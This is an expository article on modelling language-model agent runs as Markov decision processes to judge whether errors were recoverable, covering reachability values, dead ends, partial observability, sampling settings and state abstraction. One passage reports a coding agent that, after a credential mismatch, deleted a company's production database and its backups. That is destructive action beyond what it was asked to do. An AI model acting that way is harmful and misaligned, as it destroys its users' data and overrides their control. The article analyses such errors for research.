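# Modelling language-model agent runs as Markov decision processes to judge whether they can still recover

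## What a recoverability analysis needs from its model

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out tasks through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a database client. Some of its errors only add a few steps, while others make success impossible, and it is often hard to tell from a recording which kind has occurred. Recoverability analysis is the attempt to determine whether the agent could still have completed its task after a given step of a recorded run. The usual mathematical tool for such questions is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions and transition probabilities in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP, one can compute the chance of still reaching the goal from a given state.

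### An agent run and its errors

A run begins with an instruction, for example to rename a column in a company's database. A program called the harness places the instruction and a list of tools in the model's context, which is the text the model receives when it chooses its next action. The model replies with a tool call, such as a database command. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the context. This repeats until the model declares the work finished or reaches a limit on steps. A final check then determines whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide to testing such systems, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The outcome therefore depends on the environment state, which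 consists of the files, processes, databases and outside services that the agent's actions can change.

Errors in such runs are common and often do no lasting harm. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents that work through a terminal, and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. In the 1,184 failed runs, they also marked the decisive error, the one that in hindsight settled the outcome. Its median position was step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. By about step 12, half of the failed runs had passed the point after which no correct recovery followed, though the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. Only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon after that point of no recovery. In the rest, the agent kept working, and repairs aimed at the wrong problem accounted for 39%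 of all wasted steps. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which are no longer current, so the step counts may not carry over to newer agents.

A verdict on recoverability affects what to do next. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) divides responses to a failure into those that continue the task (retry, rollback, resume, replan) and those that do not continue it (halt, escalate). A wrong verdict can lead to retrying when the data are permanently lost, or halting when one more command would have restored them.

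Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to mean only that they saw no recovery, and they do not claim that none was possible. In one of their runs, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a repository's directory. The command failed without a message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. The annotators marked the run as unrecoverable from step 6, and the first error message appeared at step 23. Yet a different agent, or perhaps the same agent on another attempt, could presumably have checked its location at step 7 and moved the files.

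In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) try to separate errors that an agent did not fix from errors that no agent could have fixed. They collected 129 checkpoints, each a restorable state saved just after an agent's own error, and looked for a fix before they evaluated any agent. For 57 checkpoints they executed a sequence of permitted actions that repaired the error. For 15 they showed from the environment's code that no available operation could repair it, and for the remaining 57 they could establish neither. When 12 models then resumed from these checkpoints, 12 of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix went uncorrected in every run, including runs where the model had repair guidance, so judging by agents' failures alone would have wrongly classified those 12 errors as unrecoverable.

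### States, actions and the chance of reaching the goal

In the standard definition, which Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, an MDP has a set S of states, a set A of actions and a transition function T, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. The "Markov" part is a condition on T. Let h be a history, that is, everything the agent has seen and done so far. Then for every history h that ends in state s,

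p(s′ | h, a) = T(s′ | s, a).

The Markov property means that, given the current state, knowing earlier states and actions does not improve predictions of what comes next. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model together with its prompt, tools and sampling settings.

Abel's definition also includes a reward function and a discount factor, which makes late rewards count for less than early ones. Instead of these, a recoverability analysis needs a goal set G, the states that pass the final check. The process stops once it enters G.

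The choice of G deserves more thought than it usually gets. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps and one of the three environments that Dokme and colleagues used, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the task's own check left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. These runs reached the goal if G means "passes the check", but not if it means "the damage is gone". A faulty check can also doom a run from the start, even if the agent makes no error. Anthropic describes tasks in which the tests expected a script at a file path that the instruction never mentioned.

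With G in place, the reachability probability of a state s under a policy π, written Vπ(s), is the probability of ever reaching G from s when the agent follows π. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define it as a sum: take the probability of entering the goal for the first time at step 1, add the same probability for step 2, and so on without end. For the best possible policy one does not need to sum over whole runs, because the values of neighbouring states determine one another:

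V(s) = 1 if s is in G, and otherwise

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The value of an action is the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and the value of a state is the highest of its action values. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is instead the average of its action values, weighted by π(a | s).

These equations can have more than one solution. If every action in some state s leads straight back to s, the equation reads V(s) = V(s), which any number satisfies, including 1, although the goal is out of reach. Kolobov and colleagues point out that the true function is only one of several solutions, and their algorithm includes a step that detects and removes these traps. A simpler remedy is to take the least solution, which can be found by setting V to 0 everywhere outside G and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. After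 n rounds, V(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n actions, and as n grows the values increase to the least solution.

### Dead ends and rescue states

Kolobov and colleagues call a state a dead end if no policy has any chance of reaching the goal from it. They introduced the definition because stochastic shortest-path problems, the most widely studied class of goal-directed MDPs, rule out dead ends by assuming that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. Without that assumption, every policy may have an infinite expected cost of reaching the goal, in which case minimising that cost makes no sense.

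Their answer depends on how bad failure would be. Someone who misses a concert loses at most the value of the ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection can be the rational choice. Climbers on Everest stand to lose their lives, so the planner should first maximise the probability of success and use cost only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. Recoverability analysis as described so far maximises the probability of success but does not compare costs. The next part shows that this omission matters even in a very small example.

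*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021), a study of records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, defines two related kinds of state. A patient is in a dead-end state if a negative outcome is certain whatever treatments follow, and in a rescue state if a positive outcome is reachable with probability one. A dead end is permanent, but a patient in a rescue state still needs the right treatment at every step, because a wrong one can take them out of that state. Many states are neither, because even the best available treatment succeeds only some of the time.

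To find dead ends, Fatemi and colleagues defined an MDP with a reward of −1 on any transition to a negative outcome, zero otherwise, and no discount. The optimal value of a state, with its sign reversed, is the smallest achievable probability of a negative outcome, and it equals 1 exactly at the dead ends. A companion MDP with a reward of +1 for a positive outcome identifies rescue states in the same way. They trained neural networks to estimate both value functions from the records, and counted a state as a dead end when its estimate passed a chosen threshold. They concluded that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Nobody could go back and try another treatment on the same patient, so the 12% figure depends on how well the networks generalise from the treatments doctors chose.

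For agent runs, the medical definition agrees with Kolobov and colleagues' definition as long as every run ends in success or failure. An agent that loops forever reaches neither, which is one reason to count a run that reaches its step limit as a failure.

### A renamed column as a small MDP

Suppose an agent is told to rename a database column, and three states besides the goal are enough to describe the situation. In s0, nothing has changed. In s1, the old column is gone and the new one does not hold its data, but a backup exists. In s2, the backup is gone too.

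| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | careful migration | goal with 0.9, s1 with 0.1 |
| s0 | careless migration | goal with 0.5, s1 with 0.5 |
| s1 | restore the backup | s0 |
| s1 | delete the backup | s2 |
| s2 | anything | s2 |

Take the best policy first. State s2 leads only to itself, so the least solution gives V(s2) = 0, and s2 is a dead end. In s1 the choice lies between V(s0) and V(s2) = 0, so V(s1) = V(s0). In s0 the careful migration gives

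V(s0) = 0.9 + 0.1 × V(s1) = 0.9 + 0.1 × V(s0),

hence 0.9 × V(s0) = 0.9 and V(s0) = 1. It follows that V(s1) = 1. Both s0 and s1 are rescue states, and the loss of the column was a recoverable error.

Iterating from zero converges to the same values, and the result after n iterations is the best chance of success within n actions. From s0 that chance is 0.9 with one action, still 0.9 with two, 0.99 with three and 0.999 with five. From s1 it is 0 with one action and 0.9 with two. An agent about to reach its step limit can therefore have no chance of success from a state where the probability of success would be 1 without the limit.

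The careless migration also reaches the goal with probability 1 if the agent restores the backup after every failure, since V(s0) = 0.5 + 0.5 × V(s0) again gives 1. Under this policy, the two migrations have the same probability of reaching the goal but differ in how many actions they take on average, about 1.2 for the careful migration and 3 for the careless one.

Now take a particular agent, one that always migrates carelessly and that in s1 restores the backup with probability 0.6 and deletes it with probability 0.4. Its reachability probabilities satisfy

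V(s0) = 0.5 + 0.5 × V(s1)

V(s1) = 0.6 × V(s0) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 × V(s0).

Substituting the value of V(s1) gives V(s0) = 0.5 + 0.3 × V(s0), so V(s0) = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71, and V(s1) = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. These values measure policy-relative recoverability, the reachability probability under one fixed agent. Losing the column lowers this agent's reachability probability from 0.71 to 0.43, while the best policy's stays at 1. Deleting the backup lowers both to 0.

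In this model, always restoring would help the agent more than migrating carefully. Careful migrations would raise V(s0) to 0.9 / 0.94 ≈ 0.96 if the agent kept its 0.6 chance of restoring, while always restoring would raise it to 1 even if the agent stayed careless. A general rule from Fatemi and colleagues supports the same change. Under this rule, the probability that a policy chooses an action should be no higher than the best possible chance of a good outcome after that action. That chance is zero after deleting the backup, so the agent should never delete it, but it currently does so 40% of the time.

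In April 2026 a coding agent reached a state very like s2. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported the account of Jeremy Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS. After meeting a credential mismatch during a routine task, the agent deleted a storage volume containing the production database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. The hosting provider, Railway, carried out API deletions immediately and with no undo, as its engineer Abdelwahab explained, although deletions made through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups. The state may well have been a dead end for any policy limited to the agent's own tools, but a policy that included contacting Railway could recover from it, so a verdict on recoverability means little unless the analysis specifies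 which policies it considers.

### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic was easy because the example had finite lists of states and actions, known transition probabilities, and a policy that reads only the state. Abel describes such assumptions as common in reinforcement learning, except for the known probabilities, which a learning agent has to estimate. A language-model agent fits none of these assumptions well. A complete description of s0 would cover an entire database server and whatever depends on it, and no two runs are likely to match in every detail. The agent's actions are free-text commands, so "restore the backup" covers many different strings, some of which fail. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 were stipulated, whereas a single recorded run gives only one draw from each distribution, not the probabilities themselves. The agent also chooses based on its context, so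 its 0.6 chance of restoring may differ between two visits to s1.

Someone analysing a recorded run has to deal with these difficulties in order. They first have to choose which actions and policies count, because the maximum in the equation for V ranges over them. They then have to decide what the state contains and test whether the agent acts alike in states that look alike. It makes sense to reduce the number of states only after that test, whether by hashing or similarity, by fitting a small Markov chain to many recorded runs, or by letting the agent or a program define the states. Alternatively, they can restore an earlier state from a snapshot or by replay, rerun the agent from there and count how often it succeeds. Finally, they have to compare the results of these methods on the same run and decide how to report them.

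## Choosing which actions and policies count

Whether an error was recoverable depends on who has to recover from it. "Recoverable" can mean that some sequence of permitted actions leads from the current state to the goal, even if no existing agent would find it. It can also mean that at least one agent the operator could use would succeed from that state, or that the agent that made the error would succeed if it carried on.

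Each meaning corresponds to a class Π of policies. Let V(s, Π) be the highest reachability probability that the policies in Π achieve from state s. If any sequence of permitted actions counts, Π contains every policy that uses only those actions. If only available agents count, Π is a short list. If only the original agent counts, Π has one member, and V(s, Π) is that agent's policy-relative recoverability. Adding policies to a class can raise the value but never lower it. So if the original agent is on the list and the listed agents stay within the permitted actions,

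V(s, original agent) ≤ V(s, available agents) ≤ V(s, all permitted policies).

A state that is a dead end for all permitted policies is therefore a dead end for every agent, but a state that is a dead end for every agent may still be recoverable under some permitted policy. Some errors in *SecondChance* have a demonstrated fix that no model found, and for these the second and third values probably differ greatly.

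The right class of policies depends on the decision. An operator deciding whether to let the run continue needs the value for the original agent, and one considering handing the task to another model needs the value for the list. Before accepting a loss as final, the operator should consider all permitted policies. The analysis also needs a definition of "permitted" that settles, for example, whether restoring a lost database column counts as a recovery if the agent uses an administrator password it found in a configuration file.

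### Searching an open-ended set of actions

A classical reinforcement-learning simulator usually offers a short list of actions, such as moving in one of four directions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments in which researchers train and test agents, contrasts such predefined lists with environments that accept free text and tool calls. In those environments, an action consists mainly of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different strings of 20 tokens, and many shell commands are longer. The maximum in the equation for V ranges over all these strings.

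Most of these strings are nonsense, so a sensible search skips them. If the search finds a repair, the error was recoverable, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it was not. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that a probabilistic planning algorithm can be certain to find a plan eventually if one exists, yet run forever if there is none. Showing that no repair exists requires an argument that covers all commands at once, for example that none of the agent's tools can write to the disk that held the data. Dokme and colleagues had such arguments for only a small share of their checkpoints.

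No better search can remove this difficulty in general. Suppose the final check passes exactly when a certain file exists, and only a program P can create that file, as its last step before halting. The agent can start P but cannot otherwise affect the outcome. The state is then recoverable exactly if P halts, so a method that gave the right verdict for every P would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. The agent's own behaviour raises the same problem if its memory is unlimited. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that finite-precision transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, can carry out any computation when they run in a loop with a memory and simple tools. A fixed transformer of this kind cannot do so alone. *SoK* (2025), a review of agent security, equates predicting an agent's final state with the halting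 problem. Recordings do not help much because they are finite, and a proof of termination has to rule out all infinite executions, as *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) emphasises.

But real runs have limits. Agent frameworks such as AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI offer recursion limits or iteration caps, according to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of runaway loops, though a loop can still run on if no limit covers it. If the number of steps, the length of each command and the running time of each tool call are all limited, there are only finitely many command sequences, and the question is decidable in principle. There are still too many sequences to check in practice, since thirty 20-token commands can form about 10^2,819 of them. The limits can also change the answer, as the column example showed, so the description of what the agent may do should include the step limit.

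### Hidden information

An agent normally sees only part of the environment state. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation after each action and chooses its next action based on its past actions and observations.

Suppose that in s1 there are two backups, one intact and one corrupt, that look the same to the agent, and restoring either one erases the other. An analyst who knows which backup is intact can specify a repair that works, but a policy that relies only on what the agent can see has at most an even chance of succeeding. Anyone who claims that a repair existed should therefore state whether it could use knowledge that became available only afterwards.

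Whether success is possible at all does not depend on how much of the state the agent can observe. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) reduces this question to a graph search. The graph has an arrow from one state to another if some action leads there with positive probability. If no path of arrows leads to the goal, no policy can reach it. If there is a path, an agent that picks every action uniformly at random will follow it with positive probability, even if it never knows which state it is in. That probability can be tiny. If the path has 20 steps and only one of ten possible actions is right at each, it is 10^−20 even when every action has a certain effect.

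It is much harder to determine whether the best policy succeeds with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.5. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can do this for every partially observed model if the number of steps has no limit. They adapted an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string and change state at random. No algorithm can determine in general whether such a machine accepts at least one string with a probability above a given cutoff. This result applies to planning because a plan that can't use observations is a string of actions.

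Approximation does not avoid the problem, because even telling values above 2/3 from values below 1/3 is undecidable, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. The following summary for models with finitely many states and actions combines this result with those that Chatterjee and colleagues collect.

| Question | Agent sees the full state | Agent sees part of the state |
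|---|---|---|
| Is success possible at all? | graph search | the same graph search |
| Can a policy succeed with probability 1? | polynomial time | decidable, in exponential time |
| Does the best probability exceed a threshold? | polynomial time | undecidable without a step limit, decidable with one |

Fijalkow and colleagues also identify a class of POMDPs in which one can approximate the best probability to any desired accuracy. In this class, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so an agent that has identified the state never loses track of it. The example with two backups belongs to the class if the tool output reveals what each command did, because nothing changes which backup is intact without the agent seeing it. A shared database that other people edit during the run generally falls outside the class, because the agent may not observe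 their edits.

### Sampling and the meaning of "impossible"

Like the random agent in Chatterjee and colleagues' proof, a language model sampled without truncation gives every possible action a positive probability. The model computes a score for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has positive probability, and so does every finite text that the generation rules allow, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues note in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025).

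If a finite sequence of commands could repair the damage within the agent's limits, the agent has a positive probability of producing the whole sequence, because it produces each command with positive probability. It therefore has the same dead ends as a perfect agent under the same limits. If "unrecoverable for this agent" means that the probability of recovery is exactly zero, the verdict barely distinguishes a weak model from a strong one.

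A threshold on the probability of success solves this. Wu and colleagues, who studied reasoning problems with a single final answer, call a question accessible to a model if its probability of answering correctly under a stated sampling procedure exceeds some ε > 0. The number of attempts made a large difference in their results. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters solved none of the dice problems in their test within four attempts, 54% within 2,048 and all of them within 8,192. After further training by reinforcement learning, it solved them all within 32.

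For an agent run, one can likewise count a state as recoverable if Vπ(s) > ε, and choose ε according to how many attempts the operator would pay for. If each attempt starts afresh from the same state and succeeds with probability 0.05, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is 0.64. Failures alone never prove that the success probability is zero. The 95% upper bound on it is 0.14 after 20 independent failures, and still about 0.00037 after 8,192.

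Truncated sampling sets some token probabilities to zero, so the argument that everything is possible no longer holds. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level p (*Locally Typical Sampling*, 2022). Top-p sampling can remove reasonable continuations. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example in which the older model GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so sampling at p = 0.95 excludes "was".

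The same can happen to a repair. Suppose that in s1 the first token of the column agent's command decides between deleting the backup, with probability 0.96, and restoring it, with probability 0.04. Without truncation,

V(s0) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 × V(s0),

which gives V(s0) ≈ 0.51 and V(s1) ≈ 0.02. With top-p sampling at 0.95, the agent always deletes the backup, so V(s1) = 0 and s1 is a dead end for this agent, although the model and the database are the same as before. A real agent might still reach the restore command by another route, for instance by listing the backups first, so removing one token matters only if the alternatives disappear too. Still, a verdict about a particular agent has to include its sampling settings.

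### Likely steps and unlikely runs

A repair can be unlikely to succeed even when each of its steps is likely to. An agent that gets each of 30 necessary steps right with probability 0.8 completes all of them with probability 0.8^30, or about 0.001.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, which compares models before and after reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they measured the negative log-likelihood of actions under the base model (the model before this training), where a higher value means a less probable action. The mean was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The paper describes these values as per-token, but its formula sums over the tokens of an action. If they are sums, the difference corresponds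 to a factor of about 7 in probability. Over whole runs, the gap was far larger. The trained model's successful runs were about e^228, or 10^99, times as probable under the trained model as under the base model, compared with about e^26 times for the base model's own successful runs.

The figure of 10^99 greatly overstates the difference in the two models' chances of success. It compares exact wordings, and the base model could reach the same goal with many others. It also includes the reasoning text, which the action figures leave out. Zhu and colleagues compared the models more directly by inserting a wrong action and letting both versions of Qwen3-4B continue from the same state. On FrozenLake, a small grid game, the trained version succeeded in 51.3% of cases and the base version in 38.6%. On DeepCoder-MT, a programming benchmark, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%.

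These differences do not simply reflect better decisions in general. After an inserted error, the trained version chose the better action in 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of DeepCoder-MT states, but on states from ordinary runs it did so in only 42.8% and 46.8%. An agent's overall step quality may therefore be a poor guide to how well it recovers. The trained models' advantage in completing tasks also shrank under tight turn limits and reversed on some tasks.

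### Errors that agents did not fix

Inserted errors may differ from those that agents make by themselves. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined agents' own errors in 1,259 recorded runs in *When to Intervene?* Two language models proposed labels, and three researchers checked every one. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser tasks, agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%). On a separate set of web tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 recovered from 66 of 201 (32.8%). The median recovery took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, but the longest took 78. The web recordings contained no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some recoveries.

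On OSWorld tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 from 52.7%. All three now have newer successors. The comparison is less controlled than the one by Zhu and colleagues, because the models faced the same tasks but not the same errors, and a model that makes milder mistakes has less to repair. Even so, the results suggest that whether a run can recover depends a good deal on which agents are available. Of the tasks on which at least one model recovered from all its errors, all three did so on 7.8% and exactly one did so on 52.9%.

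Some of the 543 OSWorld errors without a recovery may have been recoverable, so they should not all be counted as dead ends. A recorded run is one draw from the agent's policy. In the column example, the original agent fails 57% of the time from s1, although the best policy always succeeds from there. Recordings are also finite, so an error that takes 78 steps to repair will look permanent if the run stops after 50.

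Duan and colleagues define recovery as the removal of the local error, but an agent can sometimes reach the goal without removing it. Agents completed the task in 20.6% of the runs in which they recovered from none of their errors. If the final check was right, no error in those completed runs was a dead end. Agents that recovered from all their errors still completed the task only 60.0% of the time.

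### Reducing the set of actions

To compute a maximum over actions, one has to replace the open-ended set of possible actions with a smaller one. Zhu and colleagues could calculate exact optimal values for FrozenLake because the game has a few fixed moves. But for DeepCoder-MT, they scored each step by the share of unit tests that the code passed.

The simplest replacement ignores the arguments of a tool call and treats each tool as one action. This can work if the tools are narrow, with one for restoring a backup and another for deleting it. It fails if the agent does everything through a shell, because tool-level actions cannot represent a policy that uses the same tool in a better way. In the column example, every command becomes the single action "use the shell", and its outcome probabilities reflect the agent's own mix of commands. With only one action there is nothing to maximise over,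 so the "best" values are the agent's own, 0.71 and 0.43, although the true maximum is 1 in both states.

Action classes keep more of the difference. The analyst labels each command by its purpose, such as inspect, restore or delete, and leaves the wording open. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), a paper on training conversational agents, uses a similar structure, in which the agent picks a strategy from a fixed list and then writes its reply freely. At selected points, the training procedure takes two strategies with two wordings each and continues the conversation from all four replies. Comparing the results shows whether differences between them come from the strategy or the wording.

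Suppose a quarter of the column agent's restore commands contain a mistake that destroys the backup. Even if the analysis lets the agent always migrate carefully and choose "restore", V(s1) is only about 0.73, although a correct command would bring it to 1. Using action classes therefore excludes policies that do the same thing more competently.

A fixed candidate set is a list of concrete commands, which the analyst can take from recorded runs, sample from several models or ask an engineer to write. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses a similar idea at the token level, with a training method that narrows the model's choices by giving zero probability to every token outside a top-p set. A candidate set excludes every repair that nobody listed. If all the candidates come from the original agent, the set will probably lack the repairs that agent rarely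 attempts, and those may matter most after an error.

Removing actions can lower the maximum value but never raise it. If the transition probabilities are right, the maximum over the reduced set is therefore a lower bound on the maximum over the full set, which may still be high when the reduced set's maximum is low. The same holds when actions are defined by tool or by class, because choosing a label and letting the agent supply the wording is a permitted policy.

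## Deciding what the state contains

A state for recoverability analysis has to include everything that affects the chance of success. If it omits something relevant, the model gives the same value to situations with different chances of success. The column example used only three states, but a real database server has many features that could matter after an error.

| Part | How it could affect the column task |
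|---|---|
| Files | The migration script contains a mistake that recurs on every run |
| Processes | An unfinished migration still holds a lock on the table |
| Databases | Another table holds a copy of the lost column |
| Outside services | The hosting provider keeps its own backups |
| Other people's actions | A colleague adds rows that restoring the backup would erase |
| Clock | The backup expires at midnight |
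| Context | The agent has not read where the backup is |
| Stored memories | A note from an earlier session names a backup that no longer exists |
| Remaining budget | The agent has one action left but needs two |

What the state must include depends on the class of policies the analyst is considering. The original agent chooses its actions by reading its context and any memories it retrieves, so both affect its chance of success. For the best permitted policy, they matter only if they hold information that the policy cannot look up again, such as an error message that appeared once. The budget and the clock matter in both cases.

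### Two decompositions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a study of agents whose users change the instructions mid-task, divides the state into two parts. The epistemic state is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information. The world state is the set of changes the agent's actions have made to the external environment. An operator can always restore an earlier epistemic state by truncating the context, but can only partly reverse the world state.

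Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by how far their effects on the world state can be reversed. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have only an acceptable remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as deleting unique data without a backup, have no acceptable remedy. The last example suggests that an action's class can depend on the state. Dropping the old column is repairable only while a backup exists, so a model that labels each tool in advance still needs to describe the state.

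The pair leaves out tokens and elapsed time because nobody can recover them and they do not affect how far to roll back. However, both affect the probability of reaching the goal, as the step limit did in the column example. The world state, as defined, also includes only changes that the agent caused, so it excludes a colleague's edits to the same table.

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* divides the state into six parts: operational state, versions of artifacts (such as documents), memory (retained claims), execution history, stored checkpoints, and validation records. Checkpoints belong in the state because the agent can return to them, and validation records help show which ones are worth returning to. In the paper's running example, the newest checkpoint of a document contains an edit that failed a required check, while an older one contains the approved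 version.

The six parts can be inconsistent with one another. A memory may describe an older version of an artifact, a checkpoint may contain unvalidated work, and the history may include a tool call whose outside effect is uncertain. Suppose that in s1 the column agent's notes contain a false statement that the backup is gone. The best policy would list the backups and find it, so the value of s1 under that policy is still 1. The agent might restore the backup with probability 0.1 and otherwise create a fresh backup that overwrites it. If the notes mislead the agent only this once, its chance of success from s1 is about 0.07 instead of 0.43. The database is the same with or without the false note, so an analysis of this agent has to record the content of the notes as well as whether they are true.

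### The full history almost never recurs

Treating the full history as the state guarantees the Markov property, because the current state then contains the entire past. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, also starts from histories, because he considers that approach arguably the most general, and notes that "no history ever repeats". In an ordinary MDP, an agent can return to a state, so transition probabilities can be estimated by counting what follows each visit, but a history only ever leads to a longer history, which leaves no repeat visits to count within a run.

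Different runs also rarely share a history for long. If each step has 20 distinct outcomes, which is low for free-text commands and their results, there are 20^30, or about 10^39, possible histories after 30 steps. With equally likely outcomes, 1,000 recorded runs average 50 per possible history after one step and 2.5 after two. After three steps, nearly nine in ten runs have a history that no other run shares.

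When some outcomes are more likely than others, runs take longer to diverge, but long histories still rarely match. If one outcome has probability 0.8 at every step and the other 19 share the rest equally, two runs have identical histories for ten steps with probability 0.012 and for 30 steps with probability of about 0.0000017. Among 1,000 runs, the expected number of pairs with identical 30-step histories is less than one.

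The resulting model is a tree in which almost every node appears in only one run. At such a node, the estimated probability of the recorded outcome is 1, because the data contain no other outcome. Every step of a failed run therefore gets the value 0 from the point where the run diverges from the others, even if the agent only listed the tables in an unusual order there. These values repeat the run's outcome, which the analyst already knew.

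To get repeated visits to the same state, the analyst needs an abstraction, a function that maps many histories to one simpler state. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that merging only identical situations saves nothing when no two are exactly alike. The analyst must therefore merge some situations that differ, and decide which differences are safe to ignore. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call one abstraction coarser than another if it merges everything the other merges. A coarser abstraction gives more visits per state but may lose the Markov property.

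*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) shows how merging states can break the Markov property, using an MDP with four states and no randomness. The abstraction merges two states that an agent acting at random visits equally often. From the merged state, a certain action appears to lead to a particular next state with probability 0.5, but knowing the previous state and action can raise that probability to 1. The agent can repeat another action any number of times without leaving the merged state, so no fixed amount of recent history is enough to tell the two original states apart.

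Agent runs have the same problem. An agent may delete a backup at step 5 and spend the next 50 steps on something else, yet the deletion still determines whether a restore command at step 56 can work.

The column example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose an analyst merges s1 (column lost, backup intact) and s2 (backup gone too) into a state m, "the column is missing", and estimates its transitions from recordings of the original agent. Some fraction p of the recorded actions in m lead back to s0, and the rest stay in m. The fitted model has

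V(m) = p × V(s0) + (1 − p) × V(m)

V(s0) = 0.5 + 0.5 × V(m).

For any p above zero, both values equal 1. The model therefore predicts certain success, although the agent succeeds from s1 only 43% of the time and never from s2. Treating runs that reach the step limit as failures partly corrects this. If only runs stuck in s2 reach the limit, V(m) becomes 0.43, which is right for s1 but too high for s2.

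### How far the state depends on the goal

A more basic objection is that environments such as browsers and terminals return text and do not define any states. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, argue that they lack four inputs that MDP analysis needs:

- a state space
- a mapping from observations to states
- certified transitions, meaning transitions that someone has checked and not just inferred from the order of events
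- a termination test.

Jeong and colleagues base their argument on the variety of goals. An agent that summarises a shop's website can ignore what is in the basket, but an agent that has to check out cannot. They argue that an abstraction that kept the Markov property for every goal would have to preserve almost every distinction in the history, and that any coarser abstraction suits only some goals. If the set of states changes with the goal, the transition function T has no fixed domain, so there is no single function to estimate, however much data is collected. The termination test has to come from the task, because nothing in the environment's output marks the task as complete. Jeong and colleagues propose a framework in which the agent constructs its own states as it acts.

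The argument is much weaker for a recoverability question, which usually concerns one recorded run with one instruction. With a single goal, one abstraction can be enough, so T can have a fixed domain. The final check serves as the termination test. The analyst still has to construct the states, map tool results to them and check that the recorded transitions took place. In the run where the agent built a website in the wrong directory, the change of directory failed silently, and a mapping based on the text alone would have recorded it as a successful transition.

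But the goal has to be precise. In the AppWorld runs that passed the task's check but left a duplicate payment in place, an analyst who defines success as passing the check can treat situations with and without the duplicate as the same state, while one who defines it as undoing the damage has to separate them. A study that pools runs from many tasks has many goals, so the original argument applies to it more strongly.

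The claim about an abstraction for all goals also seems too strong. Jeong and colleagues do not prove it, and it fails for goals that concern only the final environment state. If an agent creates two files, the order in which it creates them does not affect such a goal, apart from details such as timestamps. The complete state of the machine is Markov for all these goals and still merges many histories. If the agent sees only part of that state, a probability distribution over the possible states can replace it, because Hutter notes that this distribution is also Markov.

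Jeong and colleagues object that models of partial observation assume the states whose existence is in question. This objection is hard to accept for a program in a closed container, because its memory and disk have a state whether or not anyone has described it. It is more convincing for outside services and other people. Even in a container, logs and command histories preserve much of the past, so the complete machine state may recur almost as rarely as the full history.

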